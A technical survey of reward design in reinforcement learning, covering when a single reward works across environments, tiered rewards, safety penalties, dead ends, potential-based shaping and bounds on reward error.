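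The same method works for any task that specifies which actions are allowed in each state, but it can fail for rankings of policies. Suppose the agent acts once in a first state and then, whatever it did, reaches a second state with probability q, where it acts once more. Action 1 is right in both states. The designer considers a mistake in either state equally bad, and two mistakes worse. Let the reward for the right action exceed the reward for the wrong one by x in the first state and by y in the second. A mistake in the first state lowers the expected return by x, and a mistake in the second lowers it by γqy, so the ranking requires x = γqy. The designer can satisfy this for any one positive q. If the class includes both q = 1 and q = 0.5, however, x and y must both be zero, and then even two mistakes don't lower the return. Abel and colleagues' suspicion is therefore correct for rewards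 on states and actions. A reward that also depends on the next state can handle this example, because the designer can reward the right first action only when the second state follows.

A reward that ranks trajectories correctly in one environment does so in every other environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, because the sum of rewards along a given trajectory doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. But such a ranking isn't enough to determine which policy is better when each can lead to several trajectories.

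Rewarding the prescribed action helps only a designer who already knows what the agent should do in every state, and who could program the agent to do it. It also gives a common reward only when the correct actions are the same in every environment. If the designer wants the agent to end up on the left, the correct action is action 1 in X and action 2 in Y. Rewarding either action therefore fails in one of them, while a reward of 1 for each step spent on the left works in both. A common reward has to depend on whatever stays the same across the class, which for most practical tasks is the outcome.

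### Trade-offs, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate study three families of practical tasks and require the reward to rank all policies correctly.

The first family combines several rewards. There is a theorem that if any single Markov reward reproduces the designer's ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. For example, suppose a delivery robot serves two customers, and the designer ranks policies by how well the worse-off customer does. Four policies give the customers expected returns of (3, 0), (0, 3), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The first, second and fourth tie in the designer's ranking, and a weighted sum reproduces those ties only if both weights are zero. But then the third policy ties with the rest, although it should come first, so no single Markov reward reproduces this ranking. The same theorem excludes strict priorities among rewards and "maximise one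 reward while keeping another above a threshold", except in degenerate cases. These failures occur within one environment, so no single reward can work for a class that contains it.

With risk aversion, a suitable reward may exist in one environment and fail in another. A cautious designer may prefer a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. Decision theorists usually model this preference by applying a concave function to the total. With square roots, the certain 5 is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and a Markov reward's return is not constant, no Markov reward can have a return equal to the square root of that return on every conceivable trajectory. The same holds for the other standard risk-averse functions. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already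 collected, which a Markov reward cannot take into account. In an environment that branches like a tree, the state reveals the path so far, so a suitable reward can exist. But the designer needs detailed knowledge of that environment to construct it, and it would produce different behaviour elsewhere.

Modal tasks, such as "you should always be able to return to the start", depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. Suppose two buildings have the same floor plan, but in one the storeroom door locks behind the robot. Entering the storeroom should carry a penalty only in that building, yet the state, the action and the next state are the same in both. Skalse and Abate show that for every modal task, each environment has an ordinary reward that ranks policies correctly, but no single ordinary reward does so in all environments unless the task's dependence on the transition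 probabilities makes no difference to the ranking. They reject using a separate reward for each environment, because someone would have to list by hand all the states from which the robot can return. They sketch an alternative in which the agent also learns how well it could get back to the start from each state, and its reward for the main task shrinks to zero where it could not. They have not built or tested this.

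### Ways around the proofs

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) object to defining goals as policies, since the agent then has little to work out for itself. They start from preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. The environment determines which histories can occur, but the preferences don't depend on it.

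They impose five conditions. Four are the classical ones under which a person's choices maximise an expected utility: the person can compare any two lotteries, the preferences never run in a circle, mixing two lotteries with the same third one does not change which is better, and between a better and a worse outcome there is always a mixture exactly as good as any outcome in the middle. The fifth condition concerns time. Putting the same step t in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by some factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. All five hold exactly when the utility u of a history satisfies

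u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where r is a Markov reward and the discount can vary from step to step. Neither r nor γ(t) refers to the transition probabilities, so the same pair serves every environment with those observations and actions. This is a class-wide guarantee for a whole family of goals. It does rest on a convention for comparing policies over an unlimited time, namely that the better policy is the one whose histories are preferable from some point on, and Abel and Ho point out that other conventions are possible.

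The task of using each action in exactly one state violates the fifth condition, because the designer's preference in the next state reverses: action 2 is preferred after action 1, and action 1 is preferred after action 2. A discount factor between 0 and 1 can weaken a preference but cannot reverse it. The goal in the two-route example meets the condition. If the discount drops to zero when the agent touches a bad state, later rewards don't count, so a reward of 1 at the goal is correct for every p below 1.

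Memory also removes the two-state counterexample, because the designer can reward alternating if the state records the agent's last action. More generally, Bowling and colleagues note that the four classical conditions alone guarantee that a history-dependent reward exists, equal to the gain in utility at each step. Computing it may require the agent to remember everything that has happened.

Another option is to use several rewards and set a threshold for the discounted total of each. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solves the two-state task this way with γ = 0.9. One reward gives 1 for each use of action 2 and must total at least 2, and the other gives −1 and must total at least −8. The discounted number of uses of action 2 must therefore lie between 2 and 8. It is about 4.7 for policy 12 and 5.3 for policy 21, but 0 for policy 11 and 10 for policy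 22. However, the thresholds depend on the environment. If the agent stayed in the second state after reaching it, the number would be 9 for policy 12 and 1 for policy 21, so both acceptable policies would fail.

More expressive ways of stating a task tend to be harder to optimise. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 such formalisms and found none that was both dominant in expressiveness and easy to optimise with current methods. One of the more general formalisms can require a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which is 400 rewards for 10 states and 4 actions. The comparison covers only which rankings are possible in each environment separately, so a formalism can do well in it and still provide no single specification that serves every environment.

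The designer can also keep an ordinary Markov reward and shrink the class, often without knowing any exact probabilities. In the left-right example, suppose that in every environment action 1 is more likely than action 2 to keep the agent in its current state. Infinitely many environments meet this condition, including X but not Y. Let the reward be 1 for each step on the left and −1 for each step on the right, and let D be the expected discounted return from starting on the left minus that from starting on the right. For any fixed policy, D = 2 + γkD, where k is the probability that an agent now on the left will be on the left at the next step, minus the same probability for an agent now on the right. Since k lies between −1 and 1, D = 2/(1 − γk) is always positive. The agent therefore does best by choosing the action more likely to put it on the left. In every environment of the class,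 that is action 1 when it is on the left and action 2 when it is on the right.

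## Fixing reward values by inequalities: tiers and penalties

When the task is to reach some states and avoid others, the designer can reward those outcomes directly and only has to choose the size of the rewards. Zhou and colleagues prove that one inequality between three numbers is enough to guarantee behaviour in every environment of the class, provided that the agent can never leave a goal or an obstacle after reaching it.

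### Three tiers and one inequality

They sort the states into obstacles, goals and everything else, which they call the background. The agent receives r_back for each step in a background state, and r_obs or r_goal once, when it arrives at an obstacle or a goal. These values form a Tiered Reward if

r_obs < r_back/(1 − γ) < r_goal.

The middle term, W, is the return from staying in background states forever. Reaching a goal must be worth more than W, and hitting an obstacle must be worth less. For example, with γ = 0.9 and r_back = −0.1, W is −1, so any goal reward above −1 and any obstacle reward below −1 satisfy the condition. The condition does not depend on the transition probabilities.

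The required inequalities depend on whether the agent receives the final reward once or repeatedly. If a simulator repeats that reward at every step after arrival, a goal is worth r_goal/(1 − γ) and an obstacle r_obs/(1 − γ). Both then have the same divisor as the background term, so r_obs < r_back < r_goal is sufficient.

### Why no policy dominates the optimal one

Let goal(t) be the probability that a policy has reached a goal by step t, and obs(t) the probability that it has hit an obstacle by then. Whether one policy dominates another depends on these two probabilities at every step. By the theorem, no policy dominates a policy that is optimal under a Tiered Reward.

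First, take a single run. If it reaches a goal at step t, its return is

r_back(1 + γ + … + γᵗ⁻¹) + γᵗ r_goal = W + γᵗ(r_goal − W).

If a run hits an obstacle at step t, its return is W − γᵗ(W − r_obs), and if it reaches neither a goal nor an obstacle, its return is W. The inequality makes both brackets positive, so reaching a goal later lowers the return and hitting an obstacle later raises it.

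Second, average over runs. Let g(t) and o(t) be the probabilities of arriving at a goal or an obstacle at exactly step t. The expected return is

V = W + (r_goal − W) Σ γᵗ g(t) − (W − r_obs) Σ γᵗ o(t).

Third, we replace "at exactly step t" with "by step t". Since γᵗ equals (1 − γ)(γᵗ + γᵗ⁺¹ + …), we can spread the weight γᵗ of an arrival at step t over that step and all later ones. This gives Σ γᵗ g(t) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ goal(t), and the same holds for obstacles.

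Finally, no policy dominates the optimal one. A dominating policy would have goal(t) at least as high and obs(t) at least as low for every t, with at least one of these values strictly better. Because every term has a positive weight, its return would be strictly higher than the optimal policy's, which is impossible.

Zhou and colleagues' version of the proof leaves out the runs that never end and a leftover term from the rearrangement in the third step. The two omissions cancel, so the theorem stands.

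### Three plausible rewards

They illustrate the condition on a small textbook grid with one goal and one lava cell, where the agent slips on 20% of its steps and γ is 0.9. All three of the following rewards give lava a lower value than background, and background a lower value than the goal.

| | Lava | Background | Goal | W | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | −0.1 | +1 | −1 | No, lava equals W |
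| Second | −1 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Third | −1 | −0.9 | 0 | −9 | No, lava is above W |

The third reward leads to a dominated policy. Reaching the goal is worth 9 more than wandering forever, and falling into the lava is worth 8 more, so the agent's return depends much more on ending the run quickly than on whether it ends at the goal or in the lava.

The first reward fails the condition only because the inequality is strict, but its optimal policy in this grid is still undominated, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. When the lava reward equals W, the lava term drops out of the return and the agent tries to reach the goal early. This reward can fail only when two policies reach the goal on the same schedule and one of them hits lava more often, because it gives both the same return.

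Zhou and colleagues also drew 1,000 random rewards for the same grid, all in the sensible order, and 90.5% of them led to dominated policies. The share depends on how the values are drawn, but the inequality explains why it is so high. At γ = 0.9 the background reward counts ten times, so it has to be close to zero to satisfy the inequality. If we draw three values uniformly between −1 and 1 and sort them into the sensible order, only about 8% of the triples satisfy it.

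### More tiers

A designer who knows more about the environment can add tiers for subgoals. With k tiers, of which only the top one has to be absorbing, the rewards must satisfy

r₁ < r₂/(1 − γ) < r₃/(1 − γ)² < … < r_k/(1 − γ)ᵏ⁻¹ ≤ 0.

A single step in one tier then brings a larger total penalty than staying in the next tier up forever. Zhou and colleagues compare the effect to a ratchet. From any tier, the higher tiers act like goals and the lower ones like obstacles, so the agent moves up as fast as it can and avoids dropping back.

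This argument assumes that the agent can stay in the higher tiers. Suppose a state in tier 3 leads only to tier 1, where the agent remains forever. With γ = 0.9, an agent in tier 2 does better to stay there than to enter that state. Staying is sensible, but it means the agent does not climb as fast as it can.

They also prove a theorem for k tiers. The proof computes the return from the time spent in each tier. Read this way, the theorem rules out any policy that, at every moment, has so far spent no more time in the lowest tier than the optimal policy and at least as much in each of the others, unless the two policies' times are equal in each tier. The proof relies only on the lowest tier having the lowest reward. It would also work for six tiers with rewards of −5, −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0, so it does not justify the steep spacing.

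That spacing is expensive. In the experiments, the goal tier gets 0 and each lower tier gets the reward of the tier above it, divided by 1 − γ, minus a small constant δ. With γ = 0.99 and six tiers, the rewards below the goal are

−δ, −101δ, −10,101δ, −1,010,101δ and −101,010,101δ.

The lowest reward is about 100 million times the smallest step in magnitude. A shorter horizon reduces this ratio. At γ = 0.95, the same rule gives a lowest reward of about −168,000δ.

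### How fast agents learn from tiers

Zhou and colleagues first tested learning speed in the Flag Grid, where the agent must collect four flags in order and then go to a goal. Holding zero to four flags gives the first five tiers, and the goal is the sixth. Moves go as intended 80% of the time. With Q-learning, agents learned faster from Tiered Reward than from either of two alternatives. The first gave −1 per step and +1 at the goal. The second added potential-based shaping to the first, using the tier values to measure progress, and was slower by orders of magnitude.

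The difference came mostly from exploration. Q-learning began with every estimate at zero. Under Tiered Reward, the rewards before the goal are negative, so trying an action soon lowers its estimate below those of untried actions, and the agent keeps trying new ones. Shaping removes this effect by adding a positive amount to every step within a negative tier. When all estimates began at 100,000, agents explored under every reward, and Tiered Reward was still the fastest.

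The other main test used three small worlds from the MiniGrid collection, which the agent saw as images. PPO, a standard deep learning algorithm, again learned fastest with Tiered Reward, although in the world with four rooms it learned more slowly at first than with shaping, and the results varied widely between runs. In two of the worlds, tiers depended on the distance to the goal, so part of the advantage over the plain step penalty must come from information about roughly where the goal is. The shaping reward also included this information.

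More tiers usually helped. In four simple grid worlds, agents took less time to first reach the goal as the number of tiers rose, though this measures exploration and not the quality of the final policy. With images, the four-room world was an exception, where five tiers worked best, seven did worse, and nine did worse still.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to rounding and scaling. Deep learning works best with rewards of moderate size, so they rescaled the values to lie between −1 and 0. With nine tiers and γ = 0.99, the tier just below the goal gets a reward of about −0.00000000000001, which a neural network cannot in practice tell from the goal's 0. They reduced γ to 0.5, which changes that reward to −0.004, but a reward 20 steps away then counts for only about a millionth of its size.

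### What the inequality leaves open

The formula for V shows how much freedom remains. The ranking of policies depends only on the ratio

(W − r_obs)/(r_goal − W),

which is the loss from hitting an obstacle relative to the gain from reaching a goal. A Tiered Reward can have any positive ratio.

Let the background reward be 0 and the goal reward 1. Obstacle rewards of −1 and −100 both satisfy the inequality. Suppose the agent can take a gamble that reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and an obstacle with probability 0.1, or a safe option that reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it in the background forever. If both take the same number of steps, we can ignore the discount. The safe option is worth 0.5 under either obstacle reward. The gamble is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 if the obstacle reward is −1, and 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 if it is −100. The agent therefore gambles in the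 first case and takes the safe option in the second, although the theorem covers both. The choice changes at an obstacle reward of −4.

If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, each policy reaches a goal at a definite step, hits an obstacle at a definite step, or does neither. Every Tiered Reward then ranks policies in the same order. Policies that reach a goal rank highest, and reaching it sooner is better. Next come policies that reach neither a goal nor an obstacle, followed by those that hit an obstacle, where hitting it later is better. This is a strong guarantee for deterministic environments, and it leaves the designer no number to tune. In random environments, the designer still has to choose the ratio and may end up tuning it for each environment.

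### No penalty is large enough everywhere

A designer who wants the agent to avoid every avoidable risk might simply choose a huge penalty. Suppose a shortcut raises the agent's return by G but causes a failure with probability p, and a failure costs P. The agent takes the shortcut when

G − pP > 0, that is, when p < G/P.

With G = 0.2 and P = 100, the agent accepts any risk of failure below 0.2%. Raising P to 10,000 lowers the limit to 0.002%, but the agent will still take a shortcut that fails once in a million attempts. If the class contains environments with every positive failure probability p, no finite penalty rules out avoidable risk in all of them.

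Many designers would accept an agent that takes a one-in-a-million risk. But if safety must always come first, the task is a strict priority, and Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that a single Markov reward cannot express such a priority except in degenerate cases.

Discounting worsens the problem because it shrinks late penalties more than early ones. At γ = 0.9, a 10% chance of failing after one step has a discounted weight of 0.09, while a 20% chance of failing after 20 steps has a weight of 0.024. A larger penalty then pushes the agent more strongly towards the option that fails twice as often.

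Without discounting, every finite environment has a penalty that works. It has finitely many deterministic policies, so their failure probabilities have a smallest non-zero difference, and a large enough penalty makes that difference outweigh all other rewards. To set one penalty for a whole class, the designer needs a positive lower bound on this difference that holds in every environment in the class.

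### A threshold from size and controllability

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, turn this into a formula. They consider undiscounted tasks in which every run ends in a safe or an unsafe final state, and they define a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of an unsafe ending from every state. Their formula uses two quantities:

- The diameter D is the longest expected time to the end of a run, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish.
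- The controllability C compares two policies by the largest difference, over starting states, in their probability of ending safely. C is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies.

If the other rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the reward for an unsafe ending must be below

(R_min − R_max) · D/C,

and also below R_min. The reasoning is the same as with G and P. A less safe policy can gain at most about (R_max − R_min)D in other rewards, and it fails more often by at least C, so a penalty greater than their quotient makes the gain not worth having.

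The theorem requires C to be positive, but under its literal definition C is zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, for instance when two clear paths lead to the goal. Nangue Tasse and colleagues disregard such pairs of policies in their example. The argument still holds if C is defined as the smallest non-zero difference.

In that example, one action usually leads towards a safe ending two steps away, and the other usually leads straight to an unsafe ending. Each action has the other's effect with probability p, and every ordinary step has a reward of −1. When p is 0, D is 2 and C is 1, so the penalty must exceed 2. This threshold is exact, because the safe route has a total reward of −2 and the agent would choose the unsafe ending if its penalty were smaller than 2. When p is 0.49, C falls to 0.02 and the formula gives a threshold of 100.

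The 2023 paper also claims that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, but its example contradicts this. At p = 0.49, calculating the two returns shows that a penalty of 3 is enough. The formula gives a much larger penalty because it has to work for every set of task rewards in the range. In the 2024 version of *ROSARL*, diameter and controllability only bound the smallest sufficient penalty, and a new theorem shows that estimating that penalty accurately is NP-hard.

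Designers can choose a penalty for a whole class of environments without knowing the transition probabilities if they know certain bounds beforehand. Suppose runs last at most 100 steps on average under any policy, task rewards lie between −1 and 0, and any two policies that differ in their probability of staying safe differ by at least one percentage point. Then any penalty above 10,000 works in every environment in the class.

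Nangue Tasse and colleagues also let the agent estimate a penalty as it learns. It tracks the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty. This corresponds to setting C to 1, so the theorem does not cover it in noisy environments, although accidents lower the agent's estimates and so increase the penalty. In a simulated robot task where any collision ended the run, this method failed far less often than three standard algorithms, two of them designed for safety constraints, but it also collected less reward. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the same idea as a method that adds no settings for the designer to tune. It automates per-environment tuning by having the agent compute the penalty that a designer would otherwise choose by hand.

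### A threshold when failure is avoidable for certain

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) obtains a threshold by assuming a deterministic environment. The states from which the agent can avoid failure forever form the viability kernel, and from any other state failure is inevitable. A robot that has driven off a shelf has left the kernel even before it hits the floor. From a state in the kernel, each policy either certainly fails or certainly does not, so the difference in risk between a policy that fails and one that doesn't is always 1, and a small P can no longer make G/P large.

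What remains is the delay between leaving the kernel and failing. If failure follows within T steps and the agent can gain at most G by leaving, the penalty has to satisfy roughly

P > G/γᵀ.

At γ = 0.9, a delay of 10 steps requires a penalty of about 2.9G and a delay of 50 steps requires about 194G. Massiani and colleagues prove that if the delay has an upper limit, there is a finite penalty above which the optimal policies are the best of all safe policies. They work out the shelf example in continuous time, where the robot receives a reward of −1 per unit of time on the shelf until it reaches the far end, and +1 per unit of time while it falls. With their settings, a fall lasting 1 unit of time needs a penalty above 4.4, and a fall lasting 5 units needs one above 295. It is therefore better to penalise the earliest sign of an inevitable failure, such as leaving the shelf, than to penalise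 the crash.

The threshold also depends on the other rewards. In a simulated satellite task with γ = 0.6, Massiani and colleagues tried three of them:

- A reward of 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere needed only some positive penalty, however small.
- A reward of 1 for being near the right height at any speed needed a penalty of 111, because it also paid the satellite in states from which it was bound to crash or drift away.
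- A reward that penalised high speed and use of the thruster needed 136, because it made some safe states unattractive.

The first case also holds in every deterministic environment in which success lies inside the kernel, and it matches a Tiered Reward with a background reward of 0. Adding intermediate rewards makes tuning necessary again.

Penalties are unsuitable when the designer wants to allow some risk but limit it. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the agent can stay safe or take a fatal action with a reward of 1, and the best policy within the allowed risk takes the fatal action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the optimal policy always takes the fatal action, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, every probability of taking it is equally good, so the reward doesn't distinguish the wanted policy from the others.

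### Too large a penalty

In these deterministic environments, a penalty above the threshold does no harm in theory, because optimal policies never incur it, but agents do incur it while they are learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty for lava between 0 and 5 in a slippery grid. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. Massiani and colleagues expect very large penalties to cause poor exploration and numerical problems, and recommend the smallest sufficient penalty. They also warn that their proof no longer applies when a neural network approximates the values, because an error outside the kernel can then spread to states inside it.

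In environments where some risk is unavoidable, a large penalty can also change the optimal policy for the worse. Suppose a Tiered Reward gives 0 for background, 1 for the goal and −100 for an obstacle. If every route to the goal carries a risk q of hitting an obstacle, setting out is worthwhile only if (1 − q) − 100q is positive, so q must be below 1/101. With an unavoidable risk of 2%, the agent never sets out. With an obstacle reward of −1, it would set out at any risk below 50%, and both policies are undominated.

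### Dead ends and the priority of success

Researchers in automated planning face the same problem with dead ends, states from which no policy can reach the goal. Their standard task, the stochastic shortest path problem, is to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. If every policy might end in a dead end where costs continue forever, every policy has infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't distinguish between them.

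*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) examines finite and infinite penalties. If the agent incurs a finite penalty only on entering a dead end, a state on the way there can have a higher cost than the dead end itself. The paper therefore changes the model so that the agent can give up at any point and incur the penalty. But an agent with a penalty of 100 will give up on a goal that it could reach with certainty at a cost of 150. With an infinite penalty, a policy that fails 1% of the time ranks equal to one that fails 99% of the time.

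One solution is to compare policies on two criteria in order of priority. Teichteil-Königsbuch, in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, first maximises the probability of reaching the goal and then minimises the average cost of successful runs. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* has the same first criterion but includes the cost of failed runs in the second. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) explains that failed runs stop adding cost once the goal is out of reach, because the agent can then give up.

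An ordinary reward can express only the first priority. As *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) describes, a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, without discounting, maximises the probability of success. This holds in every finite environment without any tuning. However, a policy that takes a million steps earns the same reward as one that takes ten, if both are equally likely to succeed. Adding a discount to encourage speed breaks the guarantee. At γ = 0.9, a 60% chance of reaching the goal after one step is worth 0.54, while reaching it with certainty after ten steps is worth only 0.35.

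The strict ordering has a drawback too, because the agent will take any number of extra steps for the slightest gain in its probability of success. It prefers a 95.1% chance of success in 10,000 steps to a 95% chance in ten. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel object that neither method gives the operator direct control, since strict priority allows no trade-off and a failure penalty sets one only implicitly. They propose adding an explicit safety constraint.

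The GUBS criterion (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics) allows a trade-off between cost and the probability of reaching the goal, while always ranking a run that reaches the goal above one that does not. It gives each run a utility u(c), which falls as the cost c rises, plus a bonus K if the run reaches the goal. For example, let u(c) be 0.9ᶜ, where c is the number of steps. This is never above 1, so a bonus of at least 1 puts every successful run ahead of every failed one. Suppose K is 10, and a quick route reaches the goal with probability 0.9 in 3 steps, while a slow one reaches it with probability 0.92 in 30 steps. Runs that fail go on forever, so their utility is 0. The quick route scores 0.9 × (10 + 0.729), or about 9.66, and the slow one 0.92 × (10 + 0.042), or about 9.24. The agent therefore takes the quick route, despite its lower probability of success. It would take the slow one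 if K were above about 31.

Since u stays between 0 and 1, cost can never outweigh a difference in success probability greater than 1/K. If a designer knows that the success probabilities of any two policies are either equal or at least one percentage point apart, setting K just above 100 puts success first in every environment of the class, however long the runs are. The formula from *ROSARL* also depends on the diameter, because it sums task rewards without a limit.

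The drawback of this method is that the agent must keep track of its accumulated cost as well as its location to choose correctly. Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability in SSPs*, note that optimal policies under GUBS are not Markovian. If the agent arrives at the same fork after 30 steps, all further values of u are below 0.05, so speed hardly matters. The slow route now scores 9.20 and the quick one 9.03, so the agent should take the slow one.

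## Which reward changes and errors are harmless in every environment

Designers often add progress bonuses to rewards like these so that agents learn faster, but a proof about the original reward doesn't cover the modified one. One family of bonuses leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. For any other change, the designer has to consider how much harm it can do.

### Bonuses that cancel out

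Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a bicycle on a line of four positions with a goal at the end. Each move earns −1, except the move that reaches the goal, which earns 100, and there is no discounting. To help the bicycle learn, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every other move towards the goal. A move forward and a move back now earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so the bicycle can collect any amount by going back and forth without ever reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. It rode in circles around its starting point.

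Charging 3 for each move back removes the loophole. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalise this repair. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

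Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket. After T steps only −Φ(s₀) and γᵀΦ(s_T) remain, and discounting shrinks the second to zero as T grows. The return of every run from s₀ therefore changes by −Φ(s₀). The transition probabilities affect how likely each run is but not the size of this change, so the ranking of policies and the regret of each policy stay the same in every environment.

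For example, take three states called start, middle and end, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for reaching the end. From the start, the agent can try a direct route, which reaches the end with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent at the start. It can also go to the middle and then to the end, and both of these moves always succeed. Let the potentials of start, middle and end be 1, 3 and 0.

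| Move | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Middle to end | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| Middle to start | 0 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| Start to end | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Start to start | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

At p = 0.5, the direct route has an expected return of 0.909 with the original rewards, and the route through the middle has 0.9. With the new rewards, they have −0.091 and −0.1. At p = 0.4, the direct route's return falls to 0.870 with the original rewards and −0.130 with the new ones, so the route through the middle is better under both. The potential lowers every return by 1, so it never changes which route is better.

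Suppose the designer adds only one of the terms, the bonus of 1.7 for entering the middle. Going back and forth between the start and the middle then earns 1.7/(1 − 0.81), or about 8.9, while going through the middle to the end earns only 2.6. With all the terms, going back and forth earns −1, the same as waiting at the start forever.

### Why other bonuses fail somewhere

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, which says that any added term of a different form fails in some environment. A version of the argument needs only the same three kinds of state. For any states s and s′, compare the bonuses for going straight from s to the end with those for going through s′:

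Δ = F(s, s′) + γF(s′, end) − F(s, end).

If Δ is zero for every pair, then F has the required form, with Φ(s) = −F(s, end). If Δ is not zero for some pair, F reverses which of these two routes is better in an environment where the agent chooses between them and the original reward is Δ/2 for the direct route and zero for the other. When Δ is positive, the direct route is better by Δ/2 before the designer adds F and worse by Δ/2 afterwards, and when Δ is negative, the reversal goes the other way. For the lone bonus of 1.7, Δ is 1.7, so the bonus reverses the choice if the direct route originally earns 0.85 more. A bonus that depends on the action can also fail in a simpler environment, where two actions lead to the same place but carry different bonuses.

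This argument lets us choose both the environment and the original reward. A change may be harmless for one reward but harmful for others, and a narrow class may not contain the environment in which a bonus fails. The chapter *Reward Shaping* notes that Ng and colleagues assumed complete transition dynamics, and that Jenner and colleagues proved a similar converse under weaker assumptions in 2022. It also traces the positive half of the result to work by Porteus in 1975.

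### Discounting and episodes that end

The added term cancels out only if it uses the same discount factor as the agent. Suppose the designer leaves γ out and adds the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Let γ be 0.99, and let the potential be 100 next to the goal and 0 at the goal. Waiting next to the goal then adds nothing to the reward, but entering the goal subtracts 100, so the agent waits unless the goal itself is worth more than 100. With the correct term, waiting subtracts 1 at every step, and the discounted total for waiting forever is 100, the same as for entering the goal.

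Without discounting, the last potential does not shrink to zero, so Klassen adds two conditions. Every policy must reach the same final state with probability 1, and there must be no rewards after that. The final state has a potential of 0.

An episode may also end in one of several states, such as a goal or an obstacle. The last potential then acts like an extra final reward. If the obstacle has a potential of 5 because it is close to the goal, an obstacle reward of −1 acts like a reward of 4. Setting the potential to 0 at every final state prevents this. A time limit causes the same problem, because it can stop the agent anywhere. After 100 steps at γ = 0.99, about 37% of the last potential remains, so the agent gains by being in a high-potential state when time runs out. Setting the potential to 0 at the cut-off fixes this. The potential then depends on time, which is allowed by Devlin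 and Kudenko's 2012 extension of the theorem, cited in *Reward Shaping*.

Within these limits, a designer can tune Φ for each environment without breaking the guarantee. Klassen notes that learning becomes easy if Φ(s) is the highest expected return available from s. Every state then has an optimal value of 0 under the new reward, so the agent only has to find the action with the highest immediate expected reward. Computing this Φ requires solving the environment, but a rough estimate may help. In one of Ng and colleagues' grids, where each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and gives a reward of −1, the estimate is −d/0.8, where d is the distance from s to the goal.

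A bad potential cannot change the best policy, but it can slow learning, as happened in Zhou and colleagues' Flag Grid. In a test on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally. But they were much less sensitive to their scale than ordinary bonuses, which made them easier to tune.

### A small error everywhere and a small error on average

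An error in the reward is a change that the designer didn't choose, so it will rarely have the form of a potential. But if the error is small on every transition, its effect is limited in every environment. Suppose an estimated reward is never more than δ away from the true one. The expected return of any policy then differs by at most δ/(1 − γ) between the two rewards. A policy that is optimal for the estimate therefore has a regret of at most

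2δ/(1 − γ).

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) prove both steps in *STARC* while proving a larger result. With δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.2 at γ = 0.9 and 2 at γ = 0.99, so the same error can do more harm to an agent that gives more weight to future rewards. This bound doesn't depend on the transition probabilities either.

A low average error on a test set doesn't guarantee low regret, though designers who learn a reward from data usually know its average error. For example, a learned reward might be correct except in one state, which makes up 0.1% of the test data. If that state has a true reward of 0 per step and a learned reward of 10, the average error is only 0.01. At γ = 0.9, an agent one step away from the state has a learned return of 90 from going there and staying. If its best alternative is a true reward of 1 at every step, it gives up a true return of 10 for a true return of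 0. With an error of 0.01 on every transition, the agent could have lost a true return of at most 0.2.

Skalse and colleagues explain that a test set can only establish accuracy on the states it contains, while optimisation sends the agent to different ones. A designer who tunes the reward in one environment would see the agent in the wrong state and could correct the reward value. But in a class of environments, each environment may lead the agent to a different error.

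The numerical difference between two rewards can also mislead about how differently they rank policies. A reward and a hundred times that reward are numerically far apart but rank policies identically. A reward multiplied by 0.001 and the same reward multiplied by −0.001 are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. A useful distance has to remove harmless changes, such as positive scaling, before comparing rewards.

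### A distance for all transition probabilities

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, does this without using the transition probabilities. The designer first chooses how much weight to give each state and action, for example equal weights. Let m(s) be the average reward for taking a random action in s and landing in a random state, and let m̄ be the average of m(s) over all states. The standardised reward is

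R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄.

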